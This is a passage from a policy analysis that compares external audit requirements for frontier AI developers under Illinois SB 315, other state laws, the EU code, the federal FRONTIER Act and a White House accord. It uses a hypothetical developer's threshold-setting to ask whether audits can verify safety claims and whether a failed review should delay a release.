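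The public version of the report should include the claim, the findings, the assurance levels, the list of refused evidence and the expiry conditions without redaction. An auditor can write all of these without revealing anything an attacker could use. If other parts are redacted, the auditor should state whether a reader of the public version would reach the same conclusions as a reader of the full one.

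### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

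The yearly audit covers every duty in section 10 of the act. That section requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report on each new model, and summarize for the state the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Because the act makes the framework's promises legally binding, the auditor checks whether the developer kept them, but not whether they are adequate.

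The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Larkfield's job records would probably count as necessary materials. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the model, but the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act would include personnel and systems.

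To protect the auditor's independence, the act forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell the developer consulting services. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the act describes does not yet exist.

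The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", and explain any material deviations and how to correct them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The act doesn't require the auditor to list evidence they were refused, give an assurance level or set an expiry date, but an auditor may include these.

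Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow.

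State officials can request access to the audit report, but the same redactions apply. The audit provisions don't entitle them to an unredacted copy. Legislators apparently expected officials to hold some, because the act exempts any unredacted reports in their possession from public records requests. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, which the redactions might hide.

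A company that breaches the framework, skips the audit or makes a misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published finding may worry the company more than the fine.

### Would the Illinois audit reach the date of a threshold?

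The act doesn't require a developer to set its thresholds before testing. A framework has to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", but a developer could write that it chooses each threshold after reviewing the results. If it followed that procedure, the auditor would have to find that it complied.

The date matters if the developer makes a promise or a claim about it. If Larkfield's framework commits it to registering every cut-off before training, a late entry breaches the framework and therefore the act. If the framework has no such commitment but Larkfield announces that it set its cut-off in advance, the auditor can test the announcement against the ban on misleading statements. Larkfield could defend a false announcement by showing that it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

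The act's rule on material changes gives the auditor some dates to check, but it covers only the framework, so it might not apply to a cut-off in an internal test plan.

An annual audit can also come many months after a release. The act has no rule about how long developers must keep test logs or job records, but they must keep the audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

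Illinois could close most of this gap with a small amendment requiring large developers to file a hash of each cut-off and decision rule with the emergency management agency before training begins. From 2027, these developers have to file an annual disclosure statement with that agency, listing their owners and contacts. Until the law is amended, a developer that wants credit for setting its thresholds early should promise in its framework to do so, because the auditor has to check that promise.

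### How other rules compare

Illinois's law follows the same basic template as California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in the other two states' laws. The table compares these laws with the European code, the federal bill and a voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

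| Rule | Outside check | Who receives the results | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yearly compliance audit | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 (in force) | None required | The public, from the developer's own reports; the state for incidents and internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
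| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None required | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, but linked to a binding law) | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yearly compliance audit, plus adequacy reviews of the largest developers | Federal officials, and the public in redacted form | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
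| White House accord (voluntary) | External auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | None |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it does not require the developer to use any. The Attorney General therefore depends on whistleblowers, watchdogs and the developer's own documents to discover a breach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts laws that rely mainly on disclosure with the independent verification that Illinois requires.

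The states also set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. According to Levi and colleagues, developers have 72 hours in Illinois and New York, but 15 days in California. An auditor in any of these states can compare incident reports with the developer's earlier claims about its safeguards.

Two other California bills from 2025 mainly concern the auditors themselves. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. The register could make it harder for a developer to hide how many auditors it had tried, but neither bill would by itself give an auditor a dated threshold to check.

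The EU's code gives officials a better view of the evidence than the American state laws do. Developers that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Officials receive these without the redactions made in any public version, while the public may see only summaries. The AI Office also has dated copies that a developer can't quietly replace. But developers write the reports themselves, and the code doesn't require them to submit their thresholds before the first tests.

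### The federal bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 September 2026, and that its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. The office of Lori Trahan, another sponsor, told Saxena that the bill would federalise frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

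The bill would require both kinds of review. Large developers would have a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. The assessor would report at least every six months.

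Like the Illinois act, the bill doesn't require developers to set thresholds before testing. But within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how developers identify their thresholds. The Under Secretary could probably use that power to require registration before training, without another vote in Congress.

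The standard for adequacy is more troubling, because safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. An assessor would have to estimate, for example, how many lives a model might save through medical research and compare that number with a small chance of mass death. Two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, and a developer could offset a worse result by forecasting larger benefits.

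The bill would also make licensed assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might accept the work. A careless assessor would mainly risk losing its licence, which could happen if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give assessors a reason to report problems, but also to list every conceivable one, which could make the serious ones harder to find.

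### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on safety controls, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess it. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

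Sending the auditor's findings to independent directors is better than sending them only to managers. But the four commitments don't include publishing the findings or giving them to the government. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. The auditor would check whether controls work "as intended", so the company's intentions would largely determine what counts as a pass. A company could keep every commitment in the accord without writing down a numerical threshold.

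### Should a failed review delay a release?

Neither the Illinois act nor the accord requires a company to postpone a release after a failed audit. A large developer must file a yearly list of its owners and contacts to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but it can still operate one after an auditor finds that it broke its framework.

The FRONTIER Act goes further, but only in extreme cases. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. If an assessment was bad but found no such risk, the developer would have 14 days to describe its remedies and the assessor another seven to judge them. The model could stay on sale in the meantime. The Act's fines would be daily, which would put more pressure on the company than a single fine. A violation that lasted 30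 days could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The case for delaying a release until the auditor reports is that some releases are hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall every copy, and even a model behind an API can do serious damage before the report appears. A company also has far more reason to answer the auditor's questions before a launch than after.

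One argument against letting auditors block releases is that auditors make mistakes. If an auditor wrongly fails 10% of sound releases, a developer with three sound releases a year has a 27% chance of at least one unjustified delay. A delay might also keep customers on an older model with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't reduce the risks from a model that the company's own staff already use. An auditor that could block a product would face heavy pressure from its client, which might make it less willing to report a failure.

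The right response depends on which of the three findings is unfavorable. If the model exceeded its cut-off and the required safeguards aren't working, the company's own framework already forbids the release, so the law should require the company to delay it. The company should be able to appeal to a second auditor chosen by the regulator.

If the developer had no threshold or set it late, the better remedy is to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold, because waiting won't help. The developer could then release it with the corresponding safeguards, or first pass a new test that the auditor designs and keeps private.

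The same remedy suits a finding of "could not be determined". Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards unless the model's success rate is below 50%, and neither Larkfield nor the auditor can show that it is. The company could keep its model on the market by switching on the filters and identity checks and showing that they meet the 1% standard. If it thinks those safeguards are unnecessary, it could hand over the job records and pay for a larger test. Under this rule, Larkfield would gain nothing by withholding evidence, and the auditor would not have to accuse anyone of cheating for the safeguards to be required.
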